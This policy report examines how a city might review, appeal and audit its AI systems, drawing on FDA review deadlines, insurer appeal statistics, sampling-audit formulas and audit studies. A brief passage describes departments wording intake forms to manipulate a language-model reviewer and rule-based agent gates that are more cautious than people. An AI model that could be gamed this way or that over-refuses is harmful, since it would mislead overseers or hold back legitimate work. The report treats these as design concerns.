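- FDA staff examined more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997. Closeness to the deadline didn't predict which of them would get a new boxed warning or leave the market for safety reasons, as Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports. Only 11 drugs left the market and 30 got a new warning, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.
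- Another team followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. It found significantly more safety problems after near-deadline approvals, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. HealthDay gives the rate as 1.9 times that of other drugs. This team also counted the FDA's safety announcements, which made up 59 of its 123 events and are often less serious than a withdrawal.
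- Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Their comparison covers the law as a whole, including the extra staff, so it could miss harm from rushed decisions if the new reviewers prevented a similar amount.

Together, these studies make it very likely that deadlines cause decisions to bunch up, and fairly plausible that some of the bunched decisions are worse. They don't support a confident estimate of the size of this effect, and the early estimates were probably too high.

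Removing formal deadlines might not stop reviewers from rushing. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their approvals in December, where an even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. No regulator they knew of had a formal year-end target, and they suggest that reviewers like to finish pending work before these dates. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious side effects, even after the researchers controlled for the disease, the year and other characteristics.

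Cohen and colleagues concede that faster approval might still benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious. But excessive caution would be a reason to lower the standard all year, not just in December.

### What carries over to AI review

The bunching almost certainly carries over, since it comes from how people behave when someone is counting late cases. A deadline therefore tends to become the usual length of a review. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the FDA's median drug review times matched its targets in 2025. If the city gave low-tier cases 40 days because the fraud score needs that long, many reviews of memo assistants would take 40 days too.

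The safety findings apply less well to AI reviews. Drug companies submit results from clinical trials that took years, while the city may get a vendor's fact sheet and a short pilot, so a rushed reviewer has less evidence to rely on. But the city can release a tool to ten employees first and change it the following week.

Deadlines are most likely to harm the work that reviewers leave until last. FDA staff usually settle a drug's label, which tells doctors about doses and dangers, at the end of a review. In 2003 they told government inspectors that deadlines made them rush it. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often after the deadlines came in. In an AI review, the conditions of approval come at the end. A reviewer with one day left can still write "a human must check the output" as a condition for the fraud score, but won't have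 time to find out whether the investigators can read that many files.

The city can protect this step with an earlier deadline. For 510(k) devices, the FDA must give the applicant a substantive response within 60 calendar days, well before the final decision is due. The city could require its reviewers to send the department their main objections by day 20 and draft conditions by day 30, leaving ten days to argue about them. Each case should also have its own due date, because making every decision due at the end of the quarter would create the city's own version of the December rush.

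Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly or using a "holding tank", in which some approvals from a busy period get another review before they become final. The city could hold any high-tier approval that a reviewer finishes in the last two days and have a colleague spend half a day reviewing the conditions. With three high-tier cases a month, this would take at most about 12 hours a month.

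Carpenter thought steady growth in the FDA's resources would do more for safety than strict time limits, though he did not want to abolish the deadlines. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the fees paid for part of that growth. An organisation that copies the deadlines without the staff leaves out the more expensive part of the arrangement.

### Adding capacity

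Besides hiring, the city can approve some uses in advance, reuse earlier reviews or let AI do some of the reading.

A *pre-approved category* describes a kind of use that needs no individual review, such as "drafts internal text with an approved tool, uses no confidential data, and an employee reads every output". The department registers the tool, names an owner and starts using it. If 30 of the 45 low-tier proposals fit such a category, the city saves 30 hours a month and the average wait falls from 6 working days to under 4. The category itself needs a proper review, because a mistake in its wording affects every tool registered under it. Someone should also check occasionally that the registered tools still fit the description.

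The 510(k) process is a large-scale example of reuse, because the manufacturer's case rests on similarity to a device already on sale. Small differences can accumulate, however, so a third device may closely resemble the second but have little in common with the first. The city can avoid this by comparing each proposal with the last system that had a full review. It should also reuse only what stays the same. If the vendor of the permit tool sells the city a similar one for street-market licences, the security check and the data contract still hold, but the error rate on permit applications is a poor guide to errors on licence applications. If reuse cuts six of the 12 medium-tier reviews from ten hours to four, it saves another 36 hours.

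AI can do some of the first reading. A language model could check whether a form is complete, find similar past cases and point out where the vendor's fact sheet contradicts the department's answers. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) sets a sensible limit on language models in a related task, deciding whether an AI agent's next action may go ahead. The models may summarise evidence and explain why a case is difficult, but fixed rules make the decision. If any rule prohibits an action, the system blocks it. If no rule matches or required evidence is missing, the system refers the action to a person.

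In 60,000 synthetic test cases, their system never allowed an action it should have stopped. They also tested it on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, which two people had judged independently. In those cases, the rule-based systems were more cautious than the people, and a language model's decisions matched the people's more closely. Excess caution uses up a review body's capacity, because every unclear case goes to the human queue. But a department can manipulate a model that reads proposals by wording its form to suit the model. The city could let the model increase the level of review for a case but never reduce it.

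Suppose AI reading saves ten of the 60 hours on each high-tier case, or 30 hours a month. Because large cases cause most of the waiting, this would shorten the queue more than the 30 hours saved through pre-approved categories, and would bring the average wait below 3 working days. The city may therefore want to cut time from the fraud score's review, but it should do so only if reviewers still find planted flaws as often as before.

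### More proposals than reviewers

AI also increases the number of proposals. An employee with a coding agent can spend an afternoon building a tool that once needed a budget and a project team. Having to request that budget used to filter out some proposals. Employees can also use a chatbot to fill in the intake form, but a person still has to read it.

At this level of utilisation, about 5% more submissions would lengthen the city's average wait from 6 working days to about 9. The FDA's device centre had that much growth in 2025, a year of deep staff cuts, according to figures from MedTech Dive. The US health department expected its AI uses to nearly double in a year. If the city's intake doubled over a year at a steady pace, with the same mix of tiers, its spare hours would run out in under three months. With all three measures in place, saving a total of 96 hours a month, the spare hours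 would last about eight months.

The city could handle many more new proposals if most of them were small tools. With two thirds of low-tier proposals in pre-approved categories, it would have 85 spare hours a month, and each extra low-tier proposal would take an average of 20 minutes to review. The reviewers could take on about 255 more a month before running out of hours, though the queue would become very long before then. Pre-approved categories are therefore the measure to start with, because registered tools take up almost none of the reviewers' time, however many there are.

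High-tier cases have no such shortcut, and each new proposal needs about 60 more hours of review. The city can limit how many proposals a department may have under review at once, so the department has to choose which it wants most. It can also charge the department for the reviewers' time, much as the FDA charges drug companies, so that money for reviewers grows with the number of cases. But the charge would give departments another reason to describe a high-tier system as medium-tier, or not to submit it at all.

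## Appeals against the review body and against the AI system's decisions

A department that can openly contest the tier assigned to its proposal has less reason to disguise the next one. A claimant whose payment stops after the fraud score flags her also needs a way to appeal. A city needs a separate procedure for her appeal because she is contesting the loss of her rent money, not a delay to a project.

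### When a team contests a refusal, a condition or a tier

The FDA has an unusually detailed procedure for drug companies that disagree with its reviewers. Under *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), a company must first ask the division that made the decision to reconsider. If the division upholds its decision, the company can appeal to the next level of management, which should respond within 30 calendar days. An official who rejects the company's proposed solution should give reasons and may suggest another way forward. The company can then appeal to another level, and eventually to the head of the agency, who may decline to hear the case.

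The official can meet the 30-day target with an interim response, such as a request for clarification, and then has another 30 days once the answer arrives. The city should therefore also limit the total time, as it does for reviews.

The FDA decides appeals using only the file the division already had. Even a new analysis of old data has to go back to the division, which might have decided differently if it had seen the analysis. This rule stops teams from saving their best evidence for more senior reviewers. If the fraud unit responds to a refusal by testing the score on local claimants, it has a revised proposal rather than an appeal.

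Organisations also have to choose whether an appeal is a fresh review or a check for error. In British health research, a refused applicant can get something close to a fresh review. According to the Health Research Authority's *Feedback or concerns*, a different ethics committee considers the same documents along with the appeal letter. By contrast, the University of Westminster's *Research ethics appeals procedure* lets researchers appeal decisions by the university's main ethics committee only for a material procedural irregularity.

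A check for error is quick, but it leaves a poor judgement in place if the committee followed its own rules. A fresh review can correct the judgement, but for a high-tier case it would take another 60 hours, more than the reviewers have to spare in a month. It also gives the applicant a second chance at a lucky result. If panels independently approve a borderline proposal half the time, a department that always appeals a first refusal to a new panel will win approval three times out of four.

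A reasonable compromise is for a second reviewer to examine only the disputed points, which might take ten hours, and give a written opinion to the person who decides the appeal:

| What the team contests | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Chief AI officer | The case proceeds in the higher tier |
| Condition | Chief AI officer, or the city manager for a high-tier case | The condition applies |
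| Refusal | The official one level above whoever refused | The system stays off |

The director of benefits decides whether to accept the fraud score's risk, so the head of the fraud unit would appeal a refusal to the city manager. The second opinion matters because without it the city manager might just back the director.

Teams could have ten working days to appeal, the same limit as at Westminster and under the University of Cambridge's *Research Ethics Review Appeals Procedure* (2012). The city could have 20 working days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the refusal should stand while the city manager sets a new date, as with a late high-tier review.

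The EU AI Act leaves most of these choices open. Under *Article 44*, notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, must give reasons when they suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate, and an appeal procedure must be available. The article doesn't specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take, or whether a withdrawn certificate stays withdrawn in the meantime.

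### What counts as winning

Few companies use the FDA's appeal procedure, and most that do appear to lose. The agency decided 140 appeals from 2003 to 2014 and granted 23 (16%). But Torrente and Kaur (2018) argue in *Formal Dispute Resolution* that many of the denials were useful to the companies. In one case, reviewers had demanded another large trial. The FDA denied the appeal but sent the existing data to an advisory committee, which voted in favour, and the drug reached the market without the trial.

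Torrente and Kaur are lawyers who represent companies in these appeals. By their count, seven of the nine products they helped with from 2015 to 2018 got an easier route to approval, although the FDA would have recorded nine denials in 12 appeals. They choose their cases carefully, so other companies probably do worse. The city should still record "refused, with an easier route" as a separate outcome. For the fraud score, that could mean upholding the refusal but accepting a test on 500 local files instead of a six-month pilot.

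An appeal can also settle a question for later cases. RAPS's *Updated Draft Guidance Describes Process* reports that the FDA, in a 2013 draft of its guidance, said these disputes "may be precedent-setting". The city could publish a half-page note on each appeal with the facts, the decision and the reason. Reviewers would then follow that decision in similar cases or explain in writing why a case is different. If three departments win the same argument about tiers, the process owner should rewrite the question that keeps producing the wrong answer.

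### Why appeals push reviewers towards approval

A department has a reason to appeal a refusal but not a bad approval, and the people a bad approval might harm usually don't know that a review took place. A reviewer can therefore avoid appeals by approving anything that might be approved on appeal.

The legal scholar Jonathan Masur developed this argument about American patents in *Patent Inflation*. He explains that an applicant who is refused a patent can appeal to a specialist court, but when the patent office grants one, there is no losing party to appeal. Appeals and reversals are expensive for the office and hurt its reputation, so it leans towards granting. The refusals that reach the court then mostly concern inventions that existing law doesn't cover. The court upholds most of them, but now and then a generous panel sides with the applicant and sets a looser precedent. The office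 then relaxes its own standard to keep a safe margin, and the cycle repeats.

Ouellette (2011), in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?*, tested the part of the argument about precedent. She accepts that the patent office leans towards granting, which other scholars have also traced to its funding and its bonuses for examiners. But of 324 rulings the court made on patentability over five years, only 25 reversed or set aside a refusal, and other cases cited those 25 less often than the rest. Masur, in *Inflation Indicators*, replied that the few reversals had outsized influence. Ouellette's citation counts are the better evidence, and they make the precedent effect look weak in patent law.

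The bias toward approval could be stronger in a city than in the patent court. The patent court also sets precedent in disputes between companies, where one side wants the patent struck down. A city review body that publishes only its appeals has no such cases, so every precedent that changes the rules would come from an appeal by a department that wanted approval.

Other pressures can outweigh the bias toward approval. The FDA's appeals are also one-sided, yet critics often accuse it of excessive caution, probably because the public blames it when a drug it approved kills people. One-sided appeals are therefore most worrying where the harm from a bad approval would get little public attention, as with the fraud score.

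### A right to challenge approvals

A right to appeal approvals is the obvious remedy, but it can balance the system only if people use it. Around 1980, the US patent office had no way to correct a patent it had issued by mistake, according to *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026). Outsiders later gained several ways to challenge a patent, but their challenges rarely reached the appeal stage. By Ouellette's figures, the office's appeal board received 12,380 appeals over refused applications in the year to September 2010, and at most 96 that could have been third-party appeals against a grant.

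The FDA generally doesn't accept these appeals from anyone but the company. It argues that outsiders are very unlikely to have the necessary information or to be able to weigh the effects on a product's development. That is a fair point about strangers to a case, but a city has people who know the file or see the results:

- The case reviewer can challenge an approval if the director never answered an objection, or answered it with something untrue.
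- Staff who use the system can challenge it if a condition isn't being met, for example if investigators are stopping payments without reading the files.
- A tenants' group or benefits charity can challenge it if the city's published summary leaves out a harm that its members have experienced.

Staff will be reluctant to challenge something their own director signed. Lancaster University's *Research Ethics Review Appeals Procedure* (2016) extends the university's policies on victimisation and harassment to people who appeal, and the city should do the same. Challenges should go to the city manager, advised by the process owner, rather than back to the director.

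Opponents of a project could use challenges to stall it. If 10% of the city's 54 monthly approvals drew a ten-hour challenge, the work would take almost all of the reviewers' spare time. Allowing challenges only for medium- and high-tier systems would cut the work to about 15 hours a month at the same rate. The approval should normally stand during the challenge, except when the system could cause people to lose income, housing or care before the city decides the challenge.

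Publishing reversals is a weaker remedy, and it may strengthen the lean toward approval. If the city publishes only the refusals it reversed, departments learn which arguments win and reviewers learn that refusing is embarrassing. The city should also publish the refusals it upheld and the approvals it withdrew, and it shouldn't judge individual reviewers by how often their decisions are reversed.

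Applicants may resist this kind of openness. The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in 2025 but paused in April 2026 after an anonymous drug company petitioned against the practice. It has since resumed, according to RSM's *Insights from FDA complete response letters*. Companies had complained that the letters could reveal confidential information, and a city's vendors might well object for the same reason.

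The reviewer's right to challenge looks like the most useful of these remedies, because the reviewer already knows the case. But no one will challenge a bad approval that goes unnoticed, so the city also needs random checks.

### When a claimant contests a decision

M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to give people affected by high-impact uses of AI "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". Agencies can adapt an existing appeals process, and should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on the person who appeals.

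The requirement has several gaps. The memorandum doesn't define "timely" or "when appropriate". An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive the requirement for a particular system after a written risk assessment, and limited pilots need to follow it only where practicable. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who gets no review can't enforce the requirement directly. Some agencies still had no appeal process for certain high-impact systems in April 2026.

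To be usable, an appeal needs at least four things.

**Notice.** People can't use an appeal they don't know about. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which only 40% of insured Americans believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or independent medical expert. The city's letter should tell the claimant that an AI system flagged the claim, what the city has decided, and how to appeal.

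A claimant whose payment is stopped needs a reason specific enough to answer. If she is told that the address on her claim doesn't match the one on her tenancy record, she can send the new lease, but she can't answer "Our system identified a risk." Although the fraud score's method is secret, the investigator has to read the file before stopping a payment and can write down what was wrong with it. If the investigator can't name anything except the score, the payment shouldn't stop.

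Appeals should go to a benefits officer from outside the fraud unit who can reverse the decision and restore the payment the same day. The officer should read the evidence before looking at the score, which could otherwise influence the second judgement as much as the first. Early evidence on letting AI agents decide such appeals is discouraging. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) tested AI systems on 11 insurance appeals. Two standard agent designs got only about half right, and they tended to overturn the denial whether or not the patient met the criteria. Eleven cases are too few to settle whether AI agents could decide appeals reliably, but M-25-21 would require a human reviewer anyway.

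**Appealing should take the claimant little work.** She should be able to appeal by phone, without resending documents the city already holds. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. On the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act (ACA), patients must request outside review themselves, and they did so for only about 4% of the denials insurers upheld in 2024.

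The city also has to decide whether to stop a claimant's payments during her appeal. When a department appeals a refusal, the system stays off because the department loses only time by waiting. A claimant who waits a month for her money may lose her home, so the city should normally keep paying her until the officer decides. The city will never recover some of the money it pays to people who did commit fraud. It could make an exception where the investigator has strong evidence, such as a forged document, but a high score alone shouldn't be enough.

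### Appeals against US health insurers

The largest set of data on appeals comes from American health insurers, some of which use algorithms when deciding what to cover. Most of the figures below concern *prior authorisation*, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it.

| Decisions | Period | Denials that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
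| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| ACA marketplace, largest insurers | 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| ACA marketplace, bills after treatment | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility stays | June 2024 | 18% | 95% |

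The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), and the 80.7% from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The later analysis covers fewer insurers, leaves out urgent requests and weights the results differently, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that insurers changed their behaviour.

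The nursing-facility figures are the closest to a test of an algorithm. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, handled half of all requests for nursing-facility stays. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves, and patients who appealed its denials won 97% of the time.

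NaviHealth has a predictive tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, as the tool came into use, according to a US Senate subcommittee report quoted in a North Dakota Legislative Assembly document (2025). A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that the company relied on the algorithm inappropriately. But naviHealth told Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps to plan care.

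These figures can't settle that dispute, because none of them separates the denials an algorithm influenced from the rest, and naviHealth's 97% is barely above the overall 95%. They do show that something went wrong with many first decisions, whether because of the tool, the staff or missing paperwork.

### Why a high reversal rate isn't an error rate

It is tempting to conclude from the 2024 figures that about 80% of Medicare Advantage denials were wrong. But people choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case are probably more likely to do it. For every 1,000 denials, patients appealed about 115 and won about 93. If every appeal reached the right answer, the same results could come from very different error rates:

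| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of wrong denials that people appealed | Share of correct denials that people appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 2% |
| 200 | 47% | 3% |
| 807 | 12% | 11% |

The last row assumes that people with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal, which is hard to believe. The first assumes that nearly everyone with a good case appeals, which is doubtful because many people don't know their rights. The truth probably lies between them, but we can't tell where from the appeal figures alone.

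A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the patient's doctor supplied later. The rules of the appeal also affect how often insurers reverse denials. HHS's inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their own denials more carefully, which could help explain why they reverse more of them than other insurers do.

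A low number of appeals does not show that the fraud score is accurate. If the people it wrongly flags are ill, frightened or about to be evicted, few of them will appeal, however bad the score is. Appeals also don't reveal the fraud that the score missed, since nobody contests a payment they received. To estimate the error rate, the city has to check a random sample that includes decisions nobody appealed.

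### Using reversals to fix the system

Reversals are still a good way to find out *how* a system fails. HHS's inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators fix whatever in the first review was causing so many reversals and collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. That detail is needed because an average would hide the insurers that most need attention. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation overall, but the rate at individual insurers ranged from 14% to 86%.

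The benefits officer who reverses a decision should record the cause, because each cause needs a different repair:

| Cause of the reversal | Who acts | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant supplied a missing document | Fraud unit | Ask for the document before stopping a payment |
| The score used wrong or outdated data | System owner and vendor | Correct the data and retest the score |
| The file contradicted the flag, but the investigator followed it | System owner | Retrain investigators and check whether they have time to read the files |
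| The investigator misread the benefit rules | Director of benefits | Clarify the rule for all staff |

Suppose investigators stop 100 payments in a month, 12 claimants appeal and nine win. Seven of the nine had recently moved house. The system owner should then check which of the 88 claimants who did not appeal had also recently moved, and have an officer review their cases again. Otherwise the city would repay the people who appealed and leave others in the same position without money. Since claimants are losing income, this is also a severity 1 incident.

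The process owner should compare the decisions reversed on appeal with the original review. If the reviewer warned about people who move house and the director overruled the objection, the director needs to reconsider accepting the risk, given the new evidence. If nobody raised the problem, reviewers should test for it in the next system that matches addresses.

The city should decide in advance what will trigger an investigation, and a count of reversals is safer than a percentage. Three reversals with the same cause in a month could be enough, whether 12 people appealed or only three.

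## Sampling audits of approvals and of live systems

In a sampling audit, the auditor picks cases at random and so can find mistakes that nobody would appeal, such as a memo assistant placed in the wrong tier.

Audits also make it easier to approve low-tier proposals quickly. The city spends one hour on each of its 45 monthly low-tier proposals, which is enough to read the form but not to try the tool. Spending three more hours on each would take 135 hours a month, but the reviewers have only 55 to spare. Auditing five randomly chosen approvals for three hours each would take 15 hours, and no department would have to wait for it. Since any approval could be chosen, every department has a reason to fill in the form truthfully.

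Under sampling, a bad tool may run for months before anyone looks at it, and most bad tools will never be sampled. This is tolerable when mistakes are small and easy to reverse. The fraud score needs its 60 hours of review before launch and audits afterwards.

Nobody is waiting for an audit, so reviewers can do it in a quiet week, but they will also be tempted to skip it when they are busy. The process owner should therefore reserve the 15 hours in advance.

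### Auditing the tier, the review and the output

A *routing audit* checks whether a proposal went to the right tier. The auditor watches an employee use the tool, answers the tiering questions again and compares the result with the tier on file. The city should include tools that departments registered under a pre-approved category and proposals that went through because a deadline passed, since no reviewer has examined them.

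A *blind re-review* checks the first reviewer's work. A second reviewer assesses the file as the department first submitted it, without seeing the first reviewer's notes, conditions or decision, because someone who knows that a respected colleague approved the case will probably look for reasons to agree. The process owner should include some refusals in the sample, since a second reviewer who receives only approvals can guess what the first one decided.

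Agreement between the two reviewers is easy to overrate. The city approves 90% of proposals. Two reviewers who each approved 90% at random, without reading anything, would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the city's reviewers agree on 90% of cases, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The written objections are more informative than the verdicts, because both reviewers might approve a tool when only one noticed that the vendor had tested it on the wrong population.

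Two medium-tier re-reviews a month would take 20 hours. The city could afford perhaps one or two full high-tier re-reviews a year.

An *output audit* checks what a live system produces. For the fraud score, the city needs to look for mistakes in both directions. In the previous section's example, investigators stopped 100 payments in a month, and 88 of those claimants didn't appeal. A benefits officer could re-examine 30 of those 88 cases at random. If six of the 30 decisions were wrong, the best estimate is that about 18 of the 88 were wrong.

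Finding fraud that the score missed takes longer. Besides the flagged files, investigators have time to check 20 others a month, or 300 in 15 months. If 1% of unflagged claims were fraudulent, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. These claimants have given no cause for suspicion, so investigators should use records the city already holds, and the city should keep paying the claimants during the check.

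### How many cases to draw

Suppose a share *p* of approvals is faulty. (The city has to define a fault beforehand, for example a wrong tier, an unmet condition or a false answer on the form.) The chance that one randomly drawn approval is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one fault with confidence *C*, the city needs that second figure to be no higher than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

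n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a faulty share of 5%, this is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 58.4, so the auditors need 59 cases.

The formula doesn't include the total number of approvals, so a sample of 59 works about as well for 50,000 approvals as for the city's 540 low-tier approvals a year. For small totals, the formula gives a slightly larger sample than needed, because auditors don't draw the same case twice. With 540 approvals, 56 would be enough.

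If 5% or more of the city's approvals were faulty, auditors checking 59 of them would find no faults less than one time in 20. A clean result is therefore evidence that the faulty share is below 5%, but it doesn't show that the other 481 approvals are all sound.

| True share faulty | Faulty approvals among 540 | Chance of finding none in 59 | Chance of finding three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 5 | 55% | 2% |
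| 5% | 27 | 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 54 | 0.2% | 94% |

If five approvals are faulty, the sample will probably miss all of them. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditors would have to check 243 approvals, nearly half the total. A small sample can therefore reveal a process that often goes wrong, but it is unlikely to find a rare dangerous tool, so the city has to rely on its tiers and triggers for that.

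A sample that contains faults also gives only a rough estimate of the fault rate. If 3 of 59 sampled approvals are faulty, the estimated rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or 6 to 76 faulty approvals overall.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every fault in the sample. If they recognise only half, a 5% fault rate looks like 2.5% and the required sample doubles to 119.

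### Drawing more of the risky cases

Suppose 60 of the 540 low-tier approvals involve personal data. These are the most likely to be in the wrong tier, but a simple random sample of 59 would include only six or seven of them.

In *stratified sampling*, the auditors divide the list into groups and sample each one separately. The city might take 30 of the 60 tools that handle personal data and 30 of the other 480. If the auditors find six faults in the first group and one in the second, the raw rate is seven in 60, or 12%. That rate is far too high an estimate for all 540 tools, because the auditors deliberately sampled more heavily from the group where they expected more faults.

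The correction weights each fault by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each tool with personal data had a one-in-two chance, so each fault among those tools counts as two. The others had a one-in-16 chance, so the single fault among them counts as 16. The estimate is 6 × 2 + 1 × 16 = 28 faulty approvals, or 5.2%.

*Risk-weighted sampling* takes this further and gives each case its own chance of selection, which might be higher for a new vendor or for a department with earlier faults. If πᵢ is the chance of drawing case i, then:

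estimated number of faults = sum of 1/πᵢ over the faulty cases found

The estimate is unbiased because a faulty case enters the sample with probability πᵢ and counts as 1/πᵢ when it does, so on average it contributes one. The auditors must know every probability before the draw, and none can be zero. If the city never samples the mayor's office, reweighting cannot reveal the faults there.

Unbiased estimates can still be unstable. In the example, one fault among the ordinary tools accounts for 16 of the estimated 28. If the auditors had found none there, the estimate would have been 12, and with two it would have been 44. The city should also investigate tips and hunches, but leave those cases out of the calculation, because nobody knows their chance of selection.

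### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether the prospect of an audit changes what people do. The experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Normally, each project had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. After the villages had won the money but before they started building, Olken told 283 of them, chosen at random, that auditors would certainly come and would read out the findings at a public meeting.

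To measure theft, Olken estimated what each road had actually cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost in honest construction. Olken treated the difference between this estimate and the village's accounts as "missing" spending.

Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that expected to be audited for certain. The estimated effect ranged from about five to nine percentage points depending on the statistical method, and some estimates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Olken summarizes the effect as eight points. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced missing spending by about $468.

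The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after the engineers had taken their measurements, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. Villages whose heads faced re-election within two years improved most, probably because those heads had more to lose from a bad report.

Even when an audit was certain to happen, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts, and would not have supported a prosecution. The auditors also didn't check who got jobs on the project, and the hiring of officials' relatives went up.

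Olken's team also ran something close to a blind re-review, in which the engineers filled in the same checklist as the auditors without sharing their answers. The two sets of scores agreed only loosely. But villages where the auditors found better paperwork had less money missing, while the auditors' scores for the physical road didn't predict missing money. Checking paperwork can apparently help detect theft, at least where a thief has to falsify the papers.

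The experiment compared a 4% chance of audit with certainty, so it doesn't show what the city's 11% chance (59 in 540) would achieve. Olken suggested that 25% or 50% might bring most of the benefit but didn't test either. However, a department considers its combined risk, and if it submits ten low-tier proposals a year, there is about a 69% chance that auditors draw at least one. The larger difference between the experiment and the city is probably what people stand to lose. Village officials risked public shame over stolen money, while a city department that ticked the wrong box might only get an email.

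### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 took effect in New York City in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

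For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and disagree about whether the law covers it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that didn't.

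The audits varied widely. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published audits and found some whose applicant scores came from a random number generator. Such audits can't show how the tool treats real people. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit on a company's website may contain little or nothing about that company's own hiring.

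Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each impact ratio could go if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and 70% could have fallen below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

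The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

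This was in effect a re-review, and it shows how much the required sample size depends on the auditor's ability to recognise faults. If the city's auditors recognised only one fault in 17, they would need more than 1,000 cases to detect a 5% fault rate, nearly twice as many as the city approves in a year.

The choice of companies was also a problem. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, explains that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. A sample from such a list can reveal poor audits but cannot include employers that should have commissioned one and didn't. The department relied on complaints to find those employers, but three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to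 take the complaint to the employer.

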